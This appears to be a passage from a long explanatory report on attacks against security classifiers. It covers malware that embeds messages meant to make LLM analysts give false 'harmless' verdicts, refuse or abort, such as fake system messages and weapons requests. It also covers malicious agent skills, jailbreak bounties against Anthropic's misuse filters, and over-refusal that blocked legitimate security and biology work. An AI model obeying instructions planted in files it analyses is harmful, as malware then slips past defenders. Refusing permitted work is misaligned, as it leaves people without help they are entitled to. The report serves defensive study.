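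An attacker who changes the bytes that an original pattern depends on may still get the verdict "malicious", because the file now matches a decoy. Further changes can move the file back and forth across the decoys' similarity threshold, so the verdict changes at many places unrelated to the original pattern. In tests on ClamAV, the team's own copying method found an average of 2.7 places where the verdict changed in an unprotected file and 725 in a protected one.

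The number of queries needed per file rose 283-fold, from 54 to 15,355. Four other methods needed even more queries against the protected scanner, so switching to one of them would not have reduced the number. Repeating each query defeats random wrong answers but not decoys, which give the same answer every time.

This setting flagged 7 more of the 7,859 test files that ClamAV classified as clean, or 0.09%. On a computer with 10,000 harmless programs, that would be about nine extra false positives. The true rate could be lower, because ClamAV may have missed some malware among those files, or higher, because the researchers used the same files to choose their settings. A vendor would have to weigh these errors against a benefit that its customers may never notice.

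The decoys also protect mainly the files used to create them. They covered 96% of the malware in the training set but less than 2% in the more recent test set, so a vendor would need to keep adding new decoys. The researchers assume that an attacker may know how the system works but cannot read its patterns or decoys. This would not hold against an attacker who could take the installed product apart, as Ashkenazy and Zini did with Cylance's.

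## Malware that carries messages for AI analysts

Customers of a counter antivirus service get a verdict on every file they submit. Malware authors may never get an answer from a large language model that reads their file after a security company obtains it. Since early 2025, some have put messages to such a model in their files anyway. They don't know whether any model will read the message, which model it will be or what that model will be able to decide, but the message takes only a few lines of text.

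### How language models came to read malware

Malware usually reaches an analyst as machine code, or as a script that its author has scrambled to make it hard to follow. Finding out what such a file does is called reverse engineering. Analysts use a program called a disassembler to turn machine code into readable instructions, which they then go through piece by piece.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how analysts began handing repetitive malware analysis work to LLMs. The earliest tools had their own specialised models. Later ones read a program's code and explained within seconds what it did, with varying success. By mid-2025, analysts were connecting general models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro directly to their disassemblers, and some of these models could also run commands on a computer.

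*Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, explains how to use a language model with IDA Pro, a widely used disassembler. The model can carry out the analyst's requests or act on information it finds in the malicious code, so whoever wrote that code has some influence over what the model does next.

Other systems run without an analyst operating them. They extract the readable text from a suspicious file and send it to an LLM, whose answer helps decide whether the file is malicious or needs a closer look. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Talos by Ryan Fetterman (2026), reports that commercial and open-source tools increasingly include this step. How much an attacker gains by misleading the model depends on how its answer is used. A wrong answer may waste an hour if the model only writes notes for an analyst, but it lets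 the malware through if the model makes the final decision.

### Why a model can mistake a file's text for an instruction

In a spam filter that adds up word weights, a word can change a message's score but not how the filter works. An LLM receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text, and has to work out which parts came from the analyst. If a sentence in the file looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, attributes it to a weakness in the architecture of today's LLMs, which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

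People rarely mistake text they are reviewing for instructions they should follow. If a manager asks an assistant to summarise the day's letters, and one letter orders the reader to throw the others away, the assistant will mention that letter in the summary. A well-behaved model likewise reports instructions it finds in a file, but defenders can't yet count on models to do this every time.

Adding a message to malware is easy because the message doesn't have to do anything when the program runs. Changing the program's working code is riskier because the program may break. In a script, the attacker can write the message as a comment, a note that the computer skips. Compiling a program into machine code removes its comments, so attackers store the message in compiled malware as data instead.

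Some malware authors want the model to report that the file is harmless. Others include a request that the model's safety training should make it decline, hoping it will refuse to analyse the file at all. Others try to make it give up before it reaches the malicious code. A refusal or an abandoned analysis produces no verdict, so the result depends on the software around the model. If that software holds the file until a person has looked at it, the attacker gains only a delay. If it lets through everything the model hasn't flagged, a refusal is as useful to the attacker as a false verdict.

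### The first messages, in 2025

The earliest example in Fetterman's study is FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 whose author named its variables after fruit. It runs in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, and gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The author added a two-line comment at the top assuring AI readers that the script was harmless, needed no analysis and only did some arithmetic, but the script contains no code for that arithmetic.

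The malware's author wanted the script to be wrongly classified as harmless, or not analysed at all. The author seems to have believed that an automated system would pass the script's text to a model, and that the model would accept a description without checking it against the code below. The author was guessing about a kind of defence, and there is no sign that they had a particular product in mind.

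FRUITSHELL was publicly available, according to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, which summarises a report by Google's threat researchers. Google listed it among five new types of malware with AI features. Some of the others call an LLM while they run, for instance to rewrite their own code. FRUITSHELL doesn't use AI at all, but its author expected defenders to use AI.

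Other attackers copied the comment. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same two lines, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so these attackers had added the comment to their own malware, which ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

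The copying shows that several attackers thought the comment was worth including. It is weak evidence that the comment worked, because copying two lines of text takes so little effort that an attacker might do it without knowing whether they help.

The second known example appeared in early June 2025, when an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet. Check Point Research found that the program collected some information about the computer and set up a connection through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But it was half finished. It prepared resources that it never used, and printed the data it had gathered on the screen instead of sending it to anyone.

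Skynet's author attempted more than FRUITSHELL's, trying to make the model drop its existing instructions, take on an unrelated role and answer that it had found no malware. Both wanted a false verdict, but Skynet's author used a command, whereas FRUITSHELL's relied mainly on a false description. The command approach depends on the model obeying text in a file over the person who asked for the analysis, and on somebody acting on the model's answer.

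Check Point gave the program to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and carried on with the analysis. Two models from one company are a small sample, and Check Point did not present the result as proof that all models were safe. It thought this message had probably not come close to working and that a successful one would need much more skill.

Nobody knows how serious the author was. Check Point considered practical interest, curiosity and a personal statement as possible motives. The Stack reports that the author stored the message under a variable name amounting to an obscene dismissal of AI, which fits a personal statement. It also quotes de Bruin, who heads a security consulting unit at Check Point, as saying the program was far below the standard of government hackers.

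Skynet was also designed to counter older defences. Analysts often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can do no harm, and Skynet checked for several signs that it was in one. A program can change its behaviour according to the result of such a check, but the message to an LLM is fixed text that Skynet's author had to write in advance, without knowing whether a model would ever read the file.

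### Forbidden requests and invented faults, in 2026

Check Point predicted in 2025 that malware authors would develop hundreds of ways to evade AI analysis, as they had with sandboxes. The examples from the following summer came from attackers running real operations, and most no longer relied on getting the model to classify the file as harmless.

In June 2026, security companies reported malicious packages on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers download Python software. They named the campaign Hades. Malware in a package can reach everyone who installs it, so security companies routinely scan new packages. According to ESET, the company Socket found that the attackers had put fake system instructions, and text on subjects that AI companies' policies forbid, before the malicious code in the Hades packages. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with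 fake nuclear weapon prompts*, reports that the forbidden subjects were biological and nuclear weapons.

According to *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, the position of the text suggests that it targets scanners that send the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. A weak system of this kind might refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before it got to the malware. The choice of subjects suggests that the attackers also expected the scanner to use a mainstream commercial model, since these are the models trained to decline questions about such weapons.

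The people behind Hades do not seem to have settled on one theory of how the defence works. ESET also cites the company StepSecurity, which studied the same broader campaign and found a direct instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The campaign therefore included attempts both to make scanners refuse and to make them give a false verdict. Attackers who could see how the scanners responded would have had less reason to try both.

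ESET describes another package, on the JavaScript collection npm, whose author repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious part. The author apparently hoped to use up the limited amount of text an LLM can take in at once. This technique depends on the scanner reading from the top and stopping at that limit, not on the model obeying or refusing anything.

macOS.Gaslight, a program for spying on Apple computers, carries a more elaborate message. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes how it steals browser data, saved passwords and command histories and lets its operator control the machine. SentinelLABS linked it with high confidence to a group of hacking operations aligned with North Korea.

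The program contains 38 fake system messages. They report expired access, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security problems in the analysis itself. The author formatted them like the text that an analysis system's software sends to its model. SentinelLABS concluded that the aim was to make the model treat its session as unreliable and then abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

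To write these messages, the author needed a more detailed picture of the defence than Skynet's author did. The messages make sense only if the reader is an AI agent that works through a file in several steps, receives status reports from the software around it and can decide to stop. SentinelLABS doesn't identify a specific system that the author was imitating. The layout may come from a real product or from a general idea of what such systems look like.

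SentinelLABS also noted that the static scanning engines on VirusTotal, which inspect a file without running it, did not detect Gaslight about a month after someone had uploaded it. The 38 messages don't explain this, because those engines don't ask an LLM what the file contains. The messages could have helped only later, when someone gave the file to a model. By then Apple had already added the file's fingerprint to the malware protection built into its computers.

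*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), published at the end of August, describes a message that ESET found in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named GuardBreaker. The attackers, a Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099, used a small script to download a program that installs further malware. They wrote the message as a comment in the script, asking for help building a nuclear weapon. They apparently wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

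ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among the target's defences. The inference is reasonable, because a comment that has no effect on the program must be meant for a reader, and this one would put off few human analysts. But the group may not have known of such a system, since the comment gave it no way to find out who would read the script. By contrast, ESET notes that in other recent attacks the group's malware checked whether two well-known analysis tools, IDA and Wireshark, were running on the same computer.

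One other example did target a specific product. According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from a malware campaign called Shai-Hulud contained a special string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the code. An attacker who writes for one product can use what is publicly known about that product, but gains nothing if the defender uses another.

The table shows the purpose of each of these messages and how the defence would have to behave for the message to help the attacker.

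| Example | Aim | What the defence would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | False "harmless" verdict or no analysis | Believe the author's description without checking the code |
| Skynet | False "harmless" verdict | Obey the file instead of the analyst, and act on the answer |
| Hades | Refusal, or false "harmless" verdict | Read the start of the file first, and pass it after a refusal; or obey the file |
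| npm package | Abandoned or incomplete analysis | Read from the top, and pass the file when the model runs out of room |
| macOS.Gaslight | Abandoned analysis or refusal | Let an agent stop early because of faults described in the file |
| GuardBreaker | Refusal | Treat the comment as a request, and pass the file after a refusal |

Attackers can't see most of what the table's last column describes, because it happens inside the defender's own software, but public information supports some of their guesses. Security companies advertise their AI tools, and the safety rules of commercial models are widely known, so an attacker can be fairly confident that some defenders use LLMs and that those models decline certain requests. The attacker has much less information about what a given company does after a refusal.

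An attacker could also test a message on a publicly available model as a stand-in for the hidden one. Neither Check Point nor SentinelLABS reports evidence that the malware's authors did this. Skynet's message failed on two models that anyone could pay to use, so its author either hadn't tested it on them or didn't mind that it failed.

### Agent skills that hide instructions from reviewers

Defenders now also have to inspect skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with some code, that teach an AI agent a new task. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of skills, describes uses ranging from data analysis to trading and system administration. Websites such as ClawHub offer thousands of them. The study dates the first coordinated malware campaign using skills to February 2026, when the group OpenSourceMalware found more than 30 malicious ones aimed at users of Claude Code and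 OpenClaw, another agent.

VirusTotal (2026) responded that month by extending Code Insight, its LLM-based analysis service, to OpenClaw skills. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reads the whole package, starting with the main instruction file and then any scripts it refers to. VirusTotal designed the service to summarise what a skill does, such as running downloaded code or reading sensitive data, rather than what its author claims. The summary should therefore disregard a false description like FRUITSHELL's.

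By October, VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) concerns malicious skills whose authors expect somebody to inspect them before an agent uses them. These authors want the reviewer to miss an instruction that the user's agent will follow, and so to judge the skill harmless. FRUITSHELL and Skynet were meant to get the same false verdict, but their messages could work only if the AI analyst noticed them.

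Attackers who wrote malicious skills also had less to guess. VirusTotal had announced in February that it was inspecting skills, and had said which model it was using and which parts of the package that model would read. Publishing such details may help an attacker plan around a review, but it also tells the people who install skills what the review covers.

### How often the messages work

Unlike the reports on single cases, Fetterman's study for Talos covers 84 different malware samples containing text meant to influence automated analysis. Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026 and sorted them into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Over those 18 months, attackers reused known methods in new malware and developed simple methods into more advanced ones.

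In Talos's test runs, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Fetterman says the approach takes little effort to add but works inconsistently. A typical message in the 84 samples probably does worse than the best techniques. Even so, 35% is far too high for a defender to ignore, and it shows that better messages can work even though Skynet's failed.

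When a message has a 35% success rate against a model, the share of malware that gets through can be lower or higher than 35%, depending on what the model and any other scanners would normally catch. For example, ordinary scanners might catch 70 of 100 malicious files, and an LLM examining the rest might normally catch 20 and miss 10. If every file carried the message, the LLM would catch 13 instead of 20, and the number of files that got through would rise from 10 to 17. With no other scanners, and an LLM that would normally catch 90 of the 100, the number would rise from 10 to about 42.

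Ordinary detection can keep working because it doesn't interpret text as a request. Schneier on Security lists several methods that still caught the type of trick used by the Hades malware, including searches for known patterns and rules about what a program does when it runs. The trick therefore mainly threatens defenders who use an LLM for the first check and trust its answer.

Because an LLM may answer the same question differently on different occasions, a defender can also have it examine a file several times and treat the file as suspicious if any run flags it. If each run independently cleared a malicious file 35% of the time, three runs would all clear it only about 4% of the time. In practice the runs would not be independent, because a message that sways a model once is more likely to sway it again, and the extra runs would also produce more false positives. Repetition helps the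 defender here, whereas Lowd and Meek expected it to help spammers defeat a filter that made random errors.

There is much less evidence from actual attacks. Ferreira's headline claims that Hades tricks AI scanners, but the analysis on Schneier's blog claims only that the text could cause trouble in weak systems. SentinelLABS examined Gaslight's code and messages but reported no test of the messages on a model. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports name no AI model or security product that GuardBreaker's comment defeated. These reports establish what the attackers intended, but not whether they succeeded.

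The lack of known successes is weak evidence that the messages fail. If a message caused a scanner to pass a file and nobody looked at the file again, the case would not appear in these reports.

### How defenders respond

Fetterman argues that defenders should keep their AI tools but build them to treat text in a sample as evidence, "never as instruction". Given a file like FRUITSHELL, such a system would report that the author describes the script as arithmetic but the code does something else, which would make the file look more suspicious.

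This is hard to put into practice because models have no dependable boundary between instructions and content. A developer can label the file as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any orders in it, but the label and the warning are also text that the model has to interpret. SentinelLABS therefore also advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether. For a script, a system could remove the comments first, because they don't affect what the script does. Gaslight's author, however, stored the messages as data inside a compiled program, where they are harder to separate from text that the program needs.

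Defenders can also limit the damage a misled model does. Check Point was most worried about systems that give an LLM the final verdict on a file written by an attacker, and perhaps permission to run commands as well. Attackers have much less reason to write messages to a model that can only add suspicion and never clear a file that another method has flagged. But such a model can't help dismiss false positives, which is one of the most tiresome parts of the job.

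BugsToday advises that when an AI system declines to process a file, the file should go to a person or another system, and nobody should treat the refusal as approval. This removes most of the benefit that GuardBreaker and part of Hades were designed to gain. It doesn't remove the delay, and ESET notes that attackers might try to trigger a human review to cause one.

Sending every refusal to a person can also take up a lot of staff time, because models refuse legitimate security work even when no attacker has planted anything. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and gives an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a security breach and its main cloud LLM refused to analyse the forensic data. A refusal is therefore a reason to look at a file more closely, but only weak evidence that the file is malicious.

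*Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) argues that defenders need to be able to adjust the safety limits of the models they use. GuardBreaker's comment would not work on a model that could describe a weapons question in a malicious script without treating it as a request. Defenders can get more control by running a model on their own hardware, which Talos's guide to reverse engineering with LLMs also covers. Cloud providers would have to know which users are really defenders, and the attacker whose test lab Sophos found had posed as a defender.

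The text can also help defenders find the malware. Fetterman reasons that a defender can always detect a message to an LLM because it has to be readable. Talos applied this idea in CAIRN, a toolkit it released in September 2026. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 search filters for traces of AI in malware, including one for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit uses information already extracted from a file, such as its readable text and its behaviour in a sandbox, so defenders don't have to download or run the malware themselves.

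A message written for an AI analyst can also get the file detected, because defenders can search for it. Suppose a file reaches many organisations and one in ten lets an LLM decide alone whether it is malicious. A message that works 35% of the time would then help the attacker in at most 3.5% of the organisations. If more than 3.5% searched for such messages and would otherwise have missed the file, the message would do the attacker more harm than good. The attackers who copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word made the search particularly easy, since a single pattern finds all their scripts.

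"Always detectable" is a little too strong in practice. A defender who searches for known sentences will miss new ones, and a broader search will also find harmless files, because programs that use LLMs contain prompts and security researchers keep examples of attacks. CAIRN grades its findings to allow for this. An AI company's web address in a file shows only that AI is involved in some way. Text meant to evade AI analysis adds a reason for suspicion. Talos names a malware family only when it has confirmed more specific traces.

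The approach is least useful for agent skills. A sentence addressed to an AI is out of place in a PowerShell script, but a skill consists largely of such sentences. A reviewer therefore can't reject a skill just for instructing an AI and has to judge whether the user would want the agent to follow each instruction.

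## Misuse filters on public AI models

The attackers who put requests about nuclear weapons in their malware hoped to trigger safeguards that AI developers built to stop people from using public models to make weapons, write malware or run scams. Developers train their models to decline such requests. Some also run misuse filters, which screen users' requests and the models' answers for dangerous content. Users can't see a filter's scores or its threshold, but they usually get some response within seconds and can then try again.

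### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its filters in detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the filter should allow and block. Anthropic's shorter public account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

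An LLM used the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful requests and answers. The researchers added translations, rewordings and imitations of known attacks, and trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

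The developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples. This lets them prepare for attacks that nobody has tried yet, whereas Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered only after someone had collected and labelled real attacks.

Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set without exceeding limits on false positives. For example, the filters could raise the refusal rate for harmless requests in a public collection of longer chats by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

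### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic was mainly concerned about what it calls universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that worked for only one question would be much less useful.

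The researchers first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They knew the system's general design, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Several of the best reports scored well mainly because of weaknesses in the automatic grading, such as its tendency to reward very long answers.

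However, the prototype had far too many false positives, like the invented spam filter with its threshold at 1. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have offered it to customers.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who never passed it.

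Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Participants had two advantages that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, while a real attacker without expertise would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off and retrain them. The challenge shows that determined people with good feedback can beat a fixed filter in under a week, but it gives little idea of how long they would need if the operators were monitoring and updating it.

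A contest also doesn't measure how often a filter obstructs ordinary users. Anthropic measured that separately, on an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. The filters blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own training. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

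### The 2026 successors

The 2025 output classifier evaluated answers without the user's questions, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless out of context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

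To reduce computation, the system runs a lightweight filter before the more demanding one. In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum, much as the early spam filters did. It adds up numbers that the AI model already produces internally as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computation. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

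The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two tend to make different mistakes, so a text that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. The probe should also be hard to imitate, because an outsider building a stand-in can't read the numbers inside Claude. But the attacks on PDFrate succeeded with a stand-in of the wrong type, so this lack of access may only slow an attacker down.

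The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack is high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
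| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the 2025 filters increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24%, the newest ones would increase it by less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues' filter refuses 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% they measured when they ran the 2025 design themselves. This comparison is fairer than the paper's main one, which uses the 0.38% from the 2025 paper and makes the improvement look larger. The new rate amounts to one request in 2,000, including any the filter is right to refuse.

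The evidence that the final version resists attack better than the one before it is also thin. Testers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries to the final version, and at the earlier version's rate they would have found one or two. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either version. But according to a footnote, outside experts did find some for the earlier one, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty can miss what better-equipped attackers would find.

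OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also screens in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage uses little compute and checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

### What the response gives away

An open refusal shows the user that something set off a safeguard, but not necessarily whether the model declined because of its training or a filter blocked the exchange. An answer that breaks off halfway suggests a filter on the output. Seeing whether a request is refused gives an attacker the kind of yes-or-no feedback that Lowd and Meek's attacks relied on. An honest user who is refused by mistake loses the answer but knows it, and can reword the request or go elsewhere.

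In June 2026, Anthropic added a milder response to blocked requests when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model launched with filters for several subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. When a filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. They can also turn switching off, in which case the conversation pauses.

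A visible switch gives an attacker about as much information as a refusal, since both show that the filter was triggered, but honest users still get help after a switch. The feedback can be misleading because the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A user may trigger a switch with text they didn't write and haven't seen.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals. If a biology filter stops a request before the model has written anything, the customer still pays. The same applies to filters against distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and against some work on building advanced LLMs. Anthropic says this is to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", so it evidently takes large-scale testing seriously. The charge makes attackers pay for each test query, but honest customers also pay when a filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic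 limits the charge to the subjects where its filters make the fewest mistakes, and does not charge for immediate refusals of cybersecurity requests.

The filter on LLM development was originally hidden. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's system card, a safety document, described limits on such requests that were "not visible to the user". The model would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

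A hidden limit gives the attacker no direct feedback, much like Facebook's hidden blocking of phishing messages. But an honest researcher could also get a deliberately weakened answer and build on it without knowing. Because nobody could tell which answers were affected, even users whose answers were never weakened had reason to doubt their results.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Customers who use Claude through its programming interface would also get a reason for each refusal. Some critics objected to the restriction itself, visible or not. The programmer Willison, for example, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

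Willison also quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit. "Visible safeguards can be probed", it said, so they have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden filter could be ready sooner and cover a narrower range of requests, with very few false positives. The spam experiments support the point about probing, but the advantage of hiding the filter may have been temporary. By September 2026, the filter on LLM development was visible and still had one of the lowest false positive rates, according to Anthropic's explanation of its charges.

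An account ban usually comes some time after the requests that prompted it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to identify who is responsible and then bans the accounts. The delay makes it harder for the user to tell which request drew attention, but by then they may already have got what they wanted.

Bans also depend on records of what users do. For Fable 5 and models at least as capable, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. All those customers give up some privacy, whether or not anyone investigates them.

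| Response | What the user learns | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Something set off a safeguard | No answer |
| Visible switch | A filter objected, and sometimes why | An answer from a weaker model |
| Hidden limit | Nothing directly | A worse answer without warning |
| Later ban | Some earlier activity led to the ban | Loss of the account if the ban is a mistake |

### Blocking too much or waiting

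Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the filters should reach only material in this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. The attacker may also mistake a successful request for a breach, even if any other model would have answered it.

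Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon showed the results to US officials on 11 June, two days after the model's launch, and that at least five other companies also contacted the government. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

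Axios's sources said the bypass exposed capabilities that threatened national security, but Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing other models is a sensible test because a bypass adds little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

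Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The block rate applies only to that technique, so, as with Lowd and Meek's retrained filters, it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block the next one.

The margin affected biologists more. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the rules with advice from experts and retraining the classifier, it reduced the number of switches on biology questions by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. The filter still blocked much of what professional researchers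 need, such as work on viruses and drug design.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had instead paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its misuse filters improved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". As a model becomes more capable, each false negative can do more harm, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Delaying the release avoids both that risk and another very wide margin, but everyone has to wait for the new model, including people whose questions no filter would have blocked.

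### Banned users who try again

Developers' threat reports show that some users adapt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI acted against it. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes another case from that report, in which Russian-speaking users seeking help with malware changed how they asked after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests. OpenAI banned these accounts too. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) explains that the company linked them to criminal groups because their users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel.

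Much of this rewording is simple. In prompt logs that attackers had left behind, Talos found no sophisticated techniques for getting past models' safeguards. Simply claiming to be authorised was usually enough.

An attacker's claim to be doing legitimate security work is plausible because defenders make many of the same requests. AI providers can respond by checking who is asking. Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals whose legitimate work its filters obstruct, and has introduced another for life scientists. As with sender reputation in email, an attacker can reword a request much more easily than they can acquire a credible identity.

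Case studies can show that users adapt, but they are less useful for measuring how fast. Hotmail could watch new spam tricks spread across its whole service, but an AI company can't see what users do after they move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A user who disappears after a ban may have given up, opened an undetected account or switched to another model.

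The number of bans is also a poor measure of the amount of misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough study, so the sample probably over-represents users who left a lot of evidence.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one of the cases involved Fable 5 or a model of the same class, and that case was distillation. This may mean that the stronger filters worked. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, and attackers may have found older models good enough.

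### What developers publish and withhold

Anthropic has published much about how its filters work. The two papers explain how the researchers generated the training data and set the thresholds, and the first includes complete sets of rules. The second gives the weights for combining the two scores and the share of traffic that reaches the second classifier. The help pages for Fable 5 list the subjects that trigger a switch and the models that answer instead. In the terms used for the PDFrate attacks, an outsider knows the type of classifier and something about its training, but has neither the training data nor the parameters.

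Sharma and colleagues say they "omit certain details to preserve system security" but do not list those details. Anthropic announced that the hidden limit on LLM development existed but did not tell users when it applied. The company publishes selected cases in its threat reports and shares further intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate.

Some outsiders have more access for testing than the public does. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's filters before and after the June changes and found them extremely strong. The company has also promised selected government agencies early access to future models and their safeguards so they can look for weaknesses.

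The published details help attackers, but they also help people whose requests the filters block. A biologist who knows that Fable 5 passes questions about viruses to another model can plan around it. The bounty results suggest that a filter can still work when attackers know its general design, because Anthropic had described the design to the participants and none found a universal jailbreak.

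## What the cases have in common and where they differ

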